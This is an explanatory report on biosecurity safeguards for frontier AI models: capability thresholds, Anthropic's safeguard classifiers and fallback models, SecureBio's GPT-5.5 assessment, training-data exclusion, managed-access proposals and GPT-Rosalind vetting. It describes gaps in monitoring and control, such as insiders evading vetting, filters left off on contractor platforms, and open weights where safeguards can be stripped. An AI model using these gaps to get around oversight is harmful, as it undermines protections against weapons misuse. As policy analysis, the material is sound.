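These results didn't settle whether Opus 4 had reached the threshold. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company had not yet determined whether the model needed the stronger protections. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told Perrigo that the model was "close enough that we can't rule it out".

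Under its policy, Anthropic had to apply ASL-3 safeguards if a model reached the threshold or if the company had not determined that the model was sufficiently far below it. If a trial's best estimate were just under a threshold but the margin of error extended above it, a company following this rule would add the stronger safeguards, and could remove them later if better evidence showed they were unnecessary. A company that waited for proof of danger would release the same model with ordinary safeguards.

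The rule gives a developer a reason to run good tests, because a vague result leads to more restrictions. But it works only if the threshold is clear, and Ho and Berg's example of an apparent 125% threshold in an Opus 4 trial suggests that outsiders could not always tell what the threshold was. The rule also becomes less useful as models improve. By June 2026 Anthropic was treating its strongest model as past the equivalent threshold unless there was compelling evidence to the contrary.

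Anthropic added narrow restrictions to Opus 4, using classifiers that checked prompts and answers for extended help with a weapons project. It did not try to block single facts that anyone could look up. Kaplan told Perrigo that the company was concentrating on the worst cases, such as a pandemic, and accepted that it would not stop every lesser misuse. Anthropic also limited how fast data could leave its systems. A large model's parameters take up a lot of space, so a slow connection gives staff more time to notice a theft.

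Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company began preparing these measures before it had a model that needed them. Without such preparation, a "not ruled out" rule would force a company to choose between delaying a release and breaking its policy.

Ho and Berg thought the decision was largely justified. Perrigo objected to Anthropic making it, because the policy was voluntary, the company judged its own compliance, and breaking the policy carried no outside penalty. A post published around the release, *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, accused the company of retreating from earlier promises.

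### Claude Fable 5 and the cost of a broad filter

In June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with extra safeguards. Claude Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, went only to selected users.

Anthropic compared the model with two capability thresholds. CB-1 covers significant help for people with basic technical training who want to make known chemical or biological weapons. CB-2 covers new weapons, and a model crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of world-leading specialists. Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1. It concluded that the model did not cross CB-2, but called the CB-2 conclusion "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

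The strongest evidence that the model had crossed CB-2 came from a harmless planning exercise. Six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease, but two of the three teams without a specialist outscored every team with one. The graders estimated that the work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI, but no team worked without the model to test that estimate.

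However, the model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new, and it tended to continue with a flawed plan even after detecting the flaw. In a separate trial, five teams used it to work on a catastrophic scenario, and all five plans had critical gaps. Anthropic could not test any of the model's biological designs in a laboratory, so it didn't know whether they would work.

The conclusion also depends on how Anthropic words the threshold. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) lists the threshold for new weapons among those the company had changed since February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the old threshold covered AI that could "significantly help" threat actors, while the new one covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise. Anthropic acknowledges that its models may give such actors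 significant uplift, so the models might well have crossed the old threshold.

The commentator thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new wording considers only whether a model can replace experts and ignores other ways it could help. The objection is a good one, because a model that makes an expert team much faster can increase the danger without replacing anyone. Anthropic itself thought Mythos 5 could probably make such a team much faster and materially more likely to succeed.

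Anthropic tightened its safeguards even though it had judged the model to be below CB-2. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the company was no longer sure that blocking a narrow set of weapons-related requests was enough. It worried about well-resourced attackers, and its models had become better at real scientific work.

Its example was a test that measured both benefit and hazard. The model had to predict whether modified versions of a harmless type of virus used to deliver gene therapy would still assemble properly. It outperformed specialised protein models using only reasoning. Anthropic took the result as good news for gene therapy and a reason for caution, on the same grounds that Bloomfield and colleagues had given. This was the weaker form of joint use, since the score was only one piece of evidence in a larger assessment.

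#### How the classifier works

Fable 5's main protection is a safeguard classifier, a smaller AI system that looks for restricted requests and outputs. When it detects one in Anthropic's apps, a weaker model answers instead, which Anthropic calls a "fallback". By August, the fallback model had changed from Claude Opus 4.8 to Claude Opus 5.

Anthropic describes three kinds of biology request: clearly harmless, dual-use and clearly harmful. The company wants its classifier to catch both dual-use and harmful requests, but no classifier can separate them perfectly from harmless ones. Anthropic therefore sets a safety margin, a band of requests that are very likely harmless but that the classifier catches anyway. With a wider margin, fewer dual-use and harmful requests get through (false negatives), but the classifier catches more harmless ones (false positives).

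At launch, the classifier's margin was so wide that it covered almost all of biology. Very few people who ask about biology are planning an attack, so nearly everyone affected must have been a legitimate user. Anthropic thought this was justified because a single serious misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise classifier would also have delayed the model by weeks or months for everyone, including people who never ask about biology.

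Anthropic reported that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. That average is a poor measure of how much fallbacks hindered scientists, because it covers all users, including programmers and lawyers. A biologist might have had a fallback in nearly every session. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi called the range of affected questions "sometimes comically" broad. The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* reports that the safeguards stopped some users' sessions in the middle of harmless tasks.

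On 7 August Anthropic updated the classifier to reroute fewer harmless biology requests. It rewrote the rules that define restricted content, described harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's own tests, the new classifier rerouted about 85% fewer biology-related requests than the old one. Fable 5 can now help people with lab results, symptoms and biology lessons, and it gives health professionals more help with clinical work.

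In August, Anthropic improved the filter without making the model less capable. This means that much of the original restriction had come from the filter's imprecision rather than from danger in the requests. The announcement gives no matching figure for false negatives and says only that the new classifier still "generally" catches harmful and dual-use research content. Outsiders therefore can't check how much protection remained, although they can see how much access improved.

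The update did little to help professional biologists. Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to Opus 5. Anthropic accepts that Fable 5 is not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development, and it plans to serve those users through managed access.

Anthropic also treats Opus 5, the weaker model, as having CB-1 capabilities. Rerouting a request to it therefore withholds only the extra ability that might help with new weapons, and other safeguards have to block help with known weapons.

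### Claude Mythos 5.1: strong scores, weak judgement

Anthropic released the next version on 1 September 2026, again in two forms. It decided that Mythos 5.1 was also below CB-2 and gave the public version, Fable 5.1, the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Vetted life scientists could apply for the less restricted form through Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program.

Judged by benchmarks alone, the model would have seemed a very capable assistant. It scored 58% on VCT, more than twice the expert average, and exceeded Anthropic's threshold for notable performance on both of the company's long virology tasks. It also matched the best of 57 skilled people on a test of designing and predicting RNA sequences.

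Anthropic does not treat small differences between such scores as important. When it updated its version of VCT, Mythos 5's score rose from 56% to 59% and Opus 5's fell from 59% to 55%, reversing their ranking even though neither model had changed. The company also plans to drop one DNA-design test because it doubts that a good result means the design would work biologically.

The decision rested mainly on what people found when they worked with the model. Anthropic lists four weaknesses that it considers disqualifying for CB-2:

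- it rarely produced new ideas;
- it accepted the user's framing and gave overoptimistic plans;
- it sometimes misrepresented what published studies had found;
- its laboratory plans were often impractical or stated guesses as firm figures.

Someone with enough expertise can catch these errors, but someone relying on the model in place of an expert probably can't, so these weaknesses are more relevant to CB-2 than a few more points on a benchmark would be.

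The evidence from human participants is thin. Biology experts gave the model a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4, where 2 means it saved an expert meaningful time. Of three chemistry experts, one rated it 0 and the other two thought it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist. In a repeat of the crop exercise with five teams, the specialists did slightly better, whereas the non-specialists had led in June. With so few teams, one unusually good or bad pair could account for the change. Anthropic also did the red-teaming on an earlier version of the model with its safeguards removed. It suspects that this version showed some of the weaknesses more strongly than the released one, and says this modestly reduces its confidence.

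#### What outside reviewers wanted

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence in September agreed that Mythos 5.1 probably did not cross CB-2, but thought the same testing would be too shallow for stronger models. They made three main requests.

They wanted more experts because the conclusion depended heavily on the opinions of a small group, possibly fewer than ten people. They also wanted new automated tests, since careful human grading may become too slow as releases speed up. As far as they knew, Anthropic had introduced no new automated test for CB-2 since May.

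The reviewers suspected that an existing test, the RNA task, understated the model's ability. People had two to three hours, while the model had two hours of tool use and a text allowance worth about $50 at public prices. The reviewers estimated that people had received two to ten times more resources. Anthropic's results give some support to the reviewers' suspicion. In another version of the task, Mythos 5.1 had 24 hours, twice the text allowance and reports from earlier attempts, and its scores improved on every measure. The earlier reports may explain part of that gain, so the effect of the extra time and text alone is unknown.

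The reviewers' third request was for Anthropic to let an independent assessor see the unpublished evidence, ask questions and publish its own conclusions. Anthropic had involved some outsiders in the biology tests, including a firm that helped run the crop exercise and experts who graded it. But it did not publish any outside organisation's judgement of whether the model crossed CB-2, although it had obtained one from METR on whether the model could automate AI research. This request seems the most urgent of the three, because more tests would not help outsiders much if only the company could see the full results.

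Anthropic has continued to offer two versions since then. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a public version with strong biology safeguards and a less restricted version for organisations whose applications are approved.

### SecureBio's assessment of GPT-5.5

SecureBio, an outside assessor, tested two pre-release versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 from 2 to 9 April 2026, with OpenAI's biological filters switched off. The later version outscored every human expert on VCT and on a test of practical molecular biology, where it scored 56.2%.

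In addition to the scored tests, three SecureBio scientists with 36 years of laboratory experience between them spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the models. They were impressed by the models' scientific reasoning. In one case, the model proposed a series of experiments that largely matched a real, unpublished follow-up study. But it also misread some papers and, when questioned further, repeated its false conclusions until someone pointed out the error. It also made simple mistakes on the programming tasks, such as wrong indentation.

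The scientists also examined what the model would discuss and found that it usually gave general direction but withheld practical detail. SecureBio thought this would probably make the model less useful to novices, but that experienced people might still benefit from high-level advice about where to focus their research, a difference that a single overall risk rating would not have shown.

SecureBio concluded that the model's potential to help experts with sophisticated planning remained a critical concern. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get past the safeguards, and it got little usable data on protein design because the model refused so many requests. Because the filters were off during testing, the assessment also could not show how well the finished product would protect the public. SecureBio gave OpenAI this evidence, but OpenAI still had to decide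 what to release and with which safeguards.

### ESM3 and Evo 2: leaving data out

Developers of open-weight tools have to decide earlier, because they can't add a filter to copies that other people run. Two groups tried to limit the hazard by changing their models' training data.

In 2024, EvolutionaryScale openly released only the smallest version of its protein model ESM3 and kept the larger ones on its own servers. It removed viral sequences and sequences linked to tightly controlled pathogens and toxins from the open version's training data. The Arc Institute was more open with Evo 2, publishing its parameters, code and training data in 2025. It left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes people, other animals and plants, out of the training data.

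Evo 2's developers treated a poor benchmark score as evidence of safety. They left data on human viruses out of the model's training, then used ProteinGym, a performance benchmark, to check that the model was bad at predicting the effects of mutations in proteins from those viruses. This makes the model less useful to vaccine researchers, who want to predict these effects. Later research found that leaving data out is not enough on its own to keep a hazardous ability out of an open-weight model.

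A developer can't take back an open-weight release, because deleting the original page leaves everyone else's copies intact.

Developers can still change or withdraw a model after launch if it stays on their servers. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June, three days after launch, following a US government directive. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reported on 1 July that both had returned with a new classifier. Keeping models on its servers also let Anthropic add protections to Opus 4 provisionally and loosen Fable 5's filter in August. A developer that is unsure about an open-weight model can only take precautions before releasing it.

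### How the companies' thresholds differ

OpenAI and Google DeepMind also use capability thresholds. The table compares Anthropic's 2026 thresholds with those in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (September 2025 version).

| Company | Help with known weapons | Help with new weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significant help for people with basic technical training | Replaces the scarce experts that a well-resourced team would need |
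| OpenAI | Meaningful help for people with basic relevant training | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process without people |
| Google DeepMind | One threshold for both: uplift to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm on a severe scale | Same threshold |

Anthropic and OpenAI have similar entries in the first column but different ones in the second. A model that greatly helped an expert without replacing one could cross OpenAI's upper threshold while staying below Anthropic's. OpenAI also uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for measuring help with known threats, so a new model doesn't look safer just because other chatbots already give similar help.

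Google DeepMind's threshold includes expected harm, so it is closer to a risk assessment than to a measure of ability. This makes it harder to check from a test score, because someone has to estimate how many people would misuse the model and what would happen if they did. For all three companies, a statement that a model is "below the threshold" means little without the company's definition of that threshold.

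### What developers leave out of their accounts

These accounts show how companies reasoned, but a company chooses what to publish and usually evaluates its own work. An error in its assumptions can go unnoticed for a long time.

Anthropic disclosed such an error in August 2026. According to The Next Web, for eleven months the classifiers Anthropic introduced in May 2025 did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges. The system also failed to send flagged conversations for review.

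Anthropic later used another model to search the conversations. Its staff read the 62 high-risk conversations that had not come from its own teams or deliberate red-teaming, and a sample of the red-teaming ones. They found no clearly concerning misuse. But the company now thinks similar failures are more likely than it had assumed, and it raised its February estimate of the risk from "very low" to "low".

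Readers of the Opus 4 announcement could not have known that the model's new protections did not cover this group. Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing the failure, and companies with no reported failures do not necessarily have better safeguards.

Outside access could partly correct this. The Next Web reports that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has some oversight of the company, could demand an external audit of the company's risk reports but had not done so by August.

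No company released the same model to similar groups with and without safeguards, so even a complete and honest account of these cases couldn't establish whether a restriction prevented any harm. The burden on legitimate users is easier to observe because they complain when a filter blocks them.

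## Proposals for tiered access and checks on users

Fable 5's filter could not identify professional virologists, so it sent everyone's virology questions to a weaker model. Under managed access, the developer instead gives a model, or a less restricted version of it, only to users who meet stated conditions. This depends on credentialing, which means checking a user's identity, institution and purpose before granting access, and later renewing or withdrawing it.

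Early in 2026, three groups published designs for managed access in biology. NTI's framework and *Know Your Scientist* would control who uses a model, while a proposal in the journal *Science* would control some of the data that models learn from. The groups supported their designs with interviews, comparisons with other fields and a few experiments on models. They had not tested the designs on users, so nobody knows how much misuse the designs would prevent or how many honest applicants they would turn away.

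### NTI's framework

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026), written for the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), covers specialised biological tools, not chatbots. Carter and Butchello first interviewed six developers and funders who had restricted access to biological tools or data, or had considered it. Interviews with 15 more people and an online workshop in September 2025 shaped the final version. The first six interviewees are a good source on practical difficulties, but not on how many other developers would accept the scheme, because all six had at least considered managed access already.

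Under the framework, a developer first gives the tool one of four risk levels, based on possible misuse scenarios for that type of tool. Carter and Butchello adapted these scenarios from the Global Risk Index. Three features can raise the level: training or validation on new experimental data, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, and the ability to work across many organisms.

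The developer then decides how much to share. Code alone may be enough for a reviewer who wants to assess the method. A skilled person with the code, the training data and enough computing power can build an equivalent model. A user with the code and trained parameters has the tool's full capabilities and can try to remove its safeguards. The developer can instead keep the tool on its own servers and let people send requests through an application programming interface (API).

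| Risk level | Example | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: very low | Predicts whether a protein will interact with other molecules | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2: low | General protein or genome model with no experimental validation | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3: medium | Designs variants of one gene-therapy virus that avoid existing immunity | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
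| 4: high | Learned from high-risk pathogen genomes and validated with new data on their variants | Legitimate users with a specific project that needs the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

API access lowers the required check by one level, because the developer can keep safeguards in place and watch for unusual use. Several interviewees thought that even counting a user's queries would help. Carter and Butchello acknowledge that many of the more advanced monitoring methods are underdeveloped.

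Each level of checks adds to the one before it. The developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a relevant institution or group to establish that users are identifiable and legitimate. The developer might also hold a video call or inspect government identification, then look for publications or other signs that users belong to the scientific community, to establish that they have a reason to use the tool. Users with a specific project would also provide evidence of it, such as a grant document or the name of a colleague who knows about the work. A university virologist could therefore use a level 3 tool through an API after a fairly simple registration, but would need to pass the identity and background checks to download it.

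Carter and Butchello adapted these steps from the checks that DNA suppliers make on customers. For high-risk orders, suppliers often also ask for signed approval from an institution's biosafety officer. A model supplies only information, which is some reason to ask less of its users.

Fairness is one of the framework's two main principles, alongside matching access to risk. Carter and Butchello warn that tests of legitimacy tend to favour people at established, well-funded institutions and disadvantage others, especially researchers in the Global South. They therefore let applicants choose among types of evidence, and someone without publications can give a reasonable explanation instead. One interviewee wanted a person, not an automated system, to judge what applicants provide. APIs can also widen access, since many people who are free to download a tool lack the computing power or technical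 skill to run it.

The weakest part of the framework is how it assigns the levels. A general model can stay at level 2 partly because nobody has validated it in a laboratory, so a developer who does less testing may face fewer restrictions. Under Anthropic's rule for Claude Opus 4, by contrast, uncertainty led to stronger safeguards. A tool's level may also rise after release, when people already have copies. The first Evo model, for example, was already public when researchers showed that the Evo models could produce working bacterial viruses. Yassif, a biosecurity specialist who commented on the framework, says NTI will next define the risk tiers more clearly and work with partners on a platform to demonstrate managed access.

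### Know Your Scientist

Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) conclude in *Know Your Scientist* that a host (whoever runs a tool for others to use) should rely less on judging the output and more on knowing the user. They reason that biological content is hard to judge. One common method compares a design with known pathogens, so it can miss a design that resembles none of them. Software also can't reliably predict whether an unfamiliar sequence would be harmful.

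Feldman and colleagues model their proposal on the "know your customer" rule in banking. Anti-money-laundering rules require banks to verify who their customers are, refuse people on sanctions lists and look for suspicious patterns in their transactions. The proposal would apply similar steps in three tiers.

In Tier I, researchers apply through their own institution (a university, company or government laboratory), which confirms their identity and vouches for the proposed use. The host decides which institutions to trust and demands more of them for riskier tools. The host also refuses anyone who is on a government exclusion list or has been convicted under biological weapons laws.

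Tier II screens the tool's outputs for similarity to known pathogens or hazardous functions. A flu vaccine researcher might trigger a flag by generating an output that resembles a viral protein, but a reviewer would see that it fits the stated project and let the work continue. The same output from someone who had claimed to study mitochondria would get a closer review.

Tier III checks for patterns that build up over time, such as repeated flags or activity that doesn't match the user's stated research. A person must review the case before the host suspends a user. Users who break the rules lose access, and an institution that repeatedly vouches for such users can lose access for all its staff. Hosts would also share a list of excluded users and institutions, so that those excluded couldn't move to another platform.

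Feldman and colleagues make a good case against relying on content filters alone. *BioSecBench-Refusal* gives their case some support, since filters for language models often blocked routine research and missed concealed hazards. But Feldman and colleagues do not compare content filters with user checks, and Tier II is itself a content filter with human review. Their design seems most useful for making the filter's mistakes less disruptive, because a reviewer can resolve a false alarm faster when the user's identity and project are already on file.

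They also draw on the US Federal Select Agent Program, in which the government decides which dangerous pathogens to regulate and assesses the security risk of individuals, while registered institutions control daily access. This is a closer precedent than banking, although a model's host can't lock away a file somebody has downloaded the way a laboratory can lock a pathogen in a freezer.

### Controlling data instead of the finished model

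The *Science* proposal would restrict a small share of newly created pathogen data before developers can train on it. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the details. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss how the proposal originated at the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference on the safety of recombinant DNA. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, but according to Bloomfield and colleagues, the researchers endorsed only the general idea of data controls at the anniversary meeting.

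The scheme has five Biosecurity Data Levels:

- Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions.
- Level 1 covers general data on viruses that infect animals, plants and other eukaryotes. Users would need managed access, with logs and limits on how much they can take.
- Level 2 covers certain traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals. Users would also have to prove their identity.
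- Level 3 covers traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread. Users would need approval for a particular use.
- Level 4 covers variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than the natural forms. Applicants would go through screening first.

At the top two levels, scientists would work in a "trusted research environment". They would run their code where the data is stored, and only outputs that pass a check could leave. OpenSAFELY already works this way with English health records. These environments have not yet handled large AI training runs, which would need far more computing power. Bloomfield and colleagues also propose that the parameters of models trained on the most hazardous data stay in the environment, so developers could not release those models as open-weight.

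Bloomfield and colleagues propose a new Pathogen Data Board, independent of the agencies that fund research, to write the rules. Researchers would classify their data before collecting it, and a local or regional committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The Board would handle the most concerning experiments. Researchers could appeal to an independent body. The proposal includes the deadline and the appeal because US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide and are difficult or impossible for applicants to challenge. The rules would apply to private companies as well as government-funded laboratories.

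Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak, because sharing data quickly can then save lives. The exemption is sensible, but it would release data on the kind of virus the scheme is mainly designed to cover, and nobody could withdraw the data once the outbreak ended.

The case for the scheme depends on how closely a model's abilities follow its training data. ESM3 and Evo 2 did worse on virus-related tests after their developers left viral data out, which suggests the data matter. Bloomfield and colleagues also assume that the most important data link a virus's genes to how it behaves. They acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and they describe their levels as hypotheses that need more testing.

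### How the designs compare

| | Carter and Butchello | Feldman and colleagues | Bloomfield and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they would control | Specialised tools at level 2 and above | Specialised tools on a host's servers | New pathogen data at level 1 and above |
| Who checks | The developer or a shared platform | The user's institution, then the host | Committees and the Board classify data; data providers check users |
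| Evidence required | From an email address to project documents | An institution's endorsement, and use that fits the stated purpose | Identity, then an approved use at higher levels |
| Who pays | Developers, with help from funders | Institutions for vetting, hosts for monitoring | Government for building the secure platform, with user fees towards running it |
| Role of benchmarks in setting the level | None | Possible, but undefined | None directly |

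None of the proposals uses a benchmark score to assign a model or dataset to a tier. Carter and Butchello mention performance benchmarks only as a way for scientists to compare similar tools on a platform. Feldman and colleagues expect hosts to use risk assessments done by others, and the work they cite includes a project to generate biothreat benchmarks. Bloomfield and colleagues can't test models that don't exist yet, but they want researchers to measure how adding or removing a dataset changes what models can do. Benchmarks could supply those measurements, and the results could justify moving a type of data up or down a level.

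A general language model is hard to fit into any of these schemes, because a single tier would treat a question about cell division like one about a dangerous virus. *BioTIER* assigns tiers to subjects rather than to the whole model. It labels each prompt by topic, organism and whether the organism is on a list of regulated pathogens, so a company could set different rules for each group of users and test whether its model follows them. This gives benchmarks a clear role in managed access, though *BioTIER* tests refusals, not ability.

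### Affiliation and intent

An institutional email address shows where someone works but not what they intend. Feldman and colleagues largely accept this objection. They expect their scheme to work best against lone actors, and they concede that a state could set up a front institution and that a careful insider could escape notice.

Both proposals for controlling tools require users to show more than an affiliation at higher risk levels. But a user with a real project may also have a hidden purpose, and a host can monitor users only while the tool stays on its servers. Carter and Butchello would let some users obtain even a level 4 model in full. They suggest secure hosting that prevents downloads as an option, but it should probably be required for the most hazardous tools.

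Monitoring may also be harder than it is in banking, because hosts of biological tools have no record of misuse comparable to banks' long experience of financial crime. Bloomfield and colleagues, who also want to detect unusual behaviour, warn that false alarms are likely because data providers don't yet have good records of normal activity.

Even an imperfect identity check makes misuse easier to trace. Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the data proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data, but that nobody should post it where "no one can track who downloads it".

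### Researchers whom the checks may exclude

Checks that rely on institutions can shut out independent researchers and people whose institutions the host doesn't know. Feldman and colleagues would let an institution sponsor an outsider and take responsibility for their conduct. They see little reason for anyone without an affiliation to have independent access to tools that could design pandemic-capable agents.

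An institution that sponsors an applicant puts its own access at risk and may gain little, so cautious institutions will often refuse. Feldman and colleagues would treat a refusal as a further sign of risk. That seems unfair to applicants whose only problem is a lack of contacts, and the ordinary route likely already excludes these same people.

NTI's more flexible evidence suits these applicants better, but it relies on what Carter and Butchello call "good-faith judgments", so two hosts could reach different decisions about the same person. CEPI, an international coalition that funds vaccine development, faces the same problem with its planned AI platform for responding to new diseases. In *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI's Pandemic Preparedness Engine*, Carter and Olsen explain that the platform will have tiered access, with clear and objective criteria set in advance by CEPI. Participants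 at a workshop in Nairobi in March 2026 stressed that decisions about who is trustworthy should depend on context. A host could combine preset criteria with attention to context by publishing its criteria and letting a reviewer make exceptions. Sarah Carter worked on both CEPI's plan and NTI's framework, so the plan is not independent support for the framework.

An appeal process would also help. Bloomfield and colleagues require one, whereas Feldman and colleagues leave the question to each host. The lack of a required appeal process is more serious in a scheme with a shared exclusion list, because one host's mistake could cut a researcher off from every other platform.

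Some scientists who would pass the checks may still stay away. One of NTI's interviewees said researchers may not want to identify themselves if they fear their interests will make them a target for funding cuts or intimidation. Others thought a platform run by the US government could put off users and developers abroad.

### The burden on academic developers

NTI's interviews provide the best evidence on cost, although they give no figures. Smaller organisations mentioned hosting fees, legal fees for licences and staff time for checking users. People at US national laboratories were confident that they already had the computers, lawyers and procedures needed. University groups, which are less prepared, would have to do much of the work.

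Carter and Butchello want funders to offer cheap or free computing and to pay for shared platforms where needed. Their interviewees also asked for template licences. Judd's *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (2026) proposes one tiered framework to replace the incompatible agreements that US agencies use for biological data.

Feldman and colleagues think the extra burden would be marginal, because researchers already seek institutional approval for laboratory work and grants. This is plausible for someone who makes a single request, but less so for a small academic host, which would have to screen outputs, keep logs and review flags for as long as the tool was available.

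Money wouldn't remove every obstacle. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), a post by a University of Virginia academic who serves on promotion committees, points out that academic careers reward open release. Promotion committees took years to recognise open-source software, and the academic expects most to give little credit for a managed release. Many journals and funders also require scientists to share their tools and data openly. One group that NTI interviewed had built a restricted model for US government agencies and found few journals that would publish results from it. Funders and journals could change their rules, but promotion committees would also have to change what they count as a contribution.

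### Open-weight alternatives

People who fail a check may be able to download a similar open-weight tool instead. Feldman and colleagues say their scheme works only if developers do not make the tools open source. Many developers already release their tools as open source, including the developers of most tools in the Global Risk Index's Red band. Hosted services can have gaps too, and Chan and colleagues list inconsistent customer verification by cloud and computing providers as a current weakness.

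Managed access can still slow the spread of a new ability that no open tool has yet matched. The length of the delay depends on how soon someone else releases an equivalent, and none of the three designs includes an estimate of that timing.

The data proposal partly answers this objection, because developers of open-weight tools also need data. At present they can only leave sensitive data out of their own training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) reports that this can weaken a chosen ability while largely sparing others, but that the effect may not last once people can modify the model. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that if access to the most sensitive data were also controlled, developers could release some models openly with less concern.

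Yassif thinks removing data that are already public would be futile and would harm research and public health. Most of the data needed for future models do not exist yet, so controls could begin with new datasets. These controls would need international support, because a dataset published in one country is available everywhere.

Nobody has settled how much data the controls would have to cover. Yassif asks whether restricting data linked to human pathogens would be enough, or whether broader biological data would need protection too. If future models can learn the abilities of concern from sequences that are already public, narrow controls will achieve little. Broader controls would affect many more scientists and still couldn't remove the public data from circulation.

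## Access programmes in operation

OpenAI and Anthropic began giving vetted biologists less restricted models in 2026, before anyone had tested the published designs for managed access on users. OpenAI started in April and has since described its checks in some detail. Anthropic opened its Life Sciences Verification Program in September. Both companies offer language models, which NTI's framework does not cover.

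### GPT-Rosalind

GPT-Rosalind is a series of OpenAI models for biology, drug discovery and medical research. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026), the company offered the first version only to US organisations with an Enterprise contract. Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026) lists Amgen, Moderna and the Allen Institute among the early customers. By June, eligible organisations in other countries could also apply, according to OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind*. The model left its preview stage in September, and OpenAI began charging published prices in October.

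OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (June 2026) describes the model that approved users get. OpenAI trained GPT-5.5 further on life-science data and taught it to answer sophisticated biology questions, while still refusing malicious requests that would meaningfully help someone make a biological weapon. OpenAI also left out the automated monitors that block unsafe answers as its general models produce them. Those monitors were the main cause of GPT-5.5's refusals in *BioSecBench-Refusal*.

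OpenAI relies mainly on vetting customers in place of the filter. Reviewers look for a legitimate life-science mission, a believable use, proper research oversight and the ability to control who logs in. Non-government applicants also go through business verification and compliance screening to catch fraudulent or unaccountable organisations.

The applicant is nearly always an organisation. OpenAI's customer guide, *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*, says that the person applying must be authorised to represent the organisation, and that a verified owner or administrator must accept the terms before anyone can start. The organisation then decides which staff get access. OpenAI requires it to admit only people with a legitimate need, remove them when the need ends and guard against insider threats. This is close to the first tier of *Know Your Scientist*, and a careful insider could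 get past both in the same way.

#### Monitoring after the answer

OpenAI looks for misuse after the model has answered. Its sources include automated classifiers, patterns across an account or organisation, information from the customer and, where available, specialist reviewers. It looks for signs of weapons work and for use that doesn't fit the approved purpose. If something seems wrong, OpenAI can ask the customer for an explanation, or it can narrow or withdraw their access.

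Reviewers can draw on what they know about the project, but they see an answer only after the user has it. This monitoring can stop a long project partway through and help investigators identify who was behind it, but it offers much less protection against a single answer that is dangerous on its own.

OpenAI also says that its review depends on how the customer has set up the model and what OpenAI can see. Drug companies have good commercial reasons to keep their research private, so the customers who most want the model may also want OpenAI to see as little as possible. Approval for GPT-Rosalind doesn't automatically turn on zero data retention, in which a provider doesn't store a customer's prompts and answers. The system card and the customer guide don't specify how much monitoring would remain for a customer with zero data retention.

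#### Two tiers

OpenAI has since divided access into two tiers. Rosalind Discovery is for everyday work such as reviewing literature, analysing data and planning experiments. It uses the 5.5 model with its own safeguards and stricter monitoring. Rosalind Research is for work at the frontier of biology and includes a newer model, GPT-6 Rosalind Research. An organisation with Discovery approval needs another review to get Research access.

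It makes sense for OpenAI to monitor less thoroughly vetted customers more closely, because it knows less about them. But this also means that a mistaken approval would do the most damage in the Research tier, where the model is strongest and monitoring is lighter. In Enterprise accounts, the newest model is off by default for its first two weeks, and an administrator has to turn it on for approved users. This gives the customer time to decide who needs it, though OpenAI still relies on the customer's judgement.

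Both tiers are for internal work only. Customers can't build GPT-Rosalind into a product for outsiders, who could otherwise use the model without going through the checks.

### The tests behind the restriction

OpenAI tested GPT-Rosalind-5.5 for usefulness and for risk, and published the results under separate headings in the system card. OpenAI calls the abilities measured in the risk tests "related but distinct" and compares them with thresholds for severe harm.

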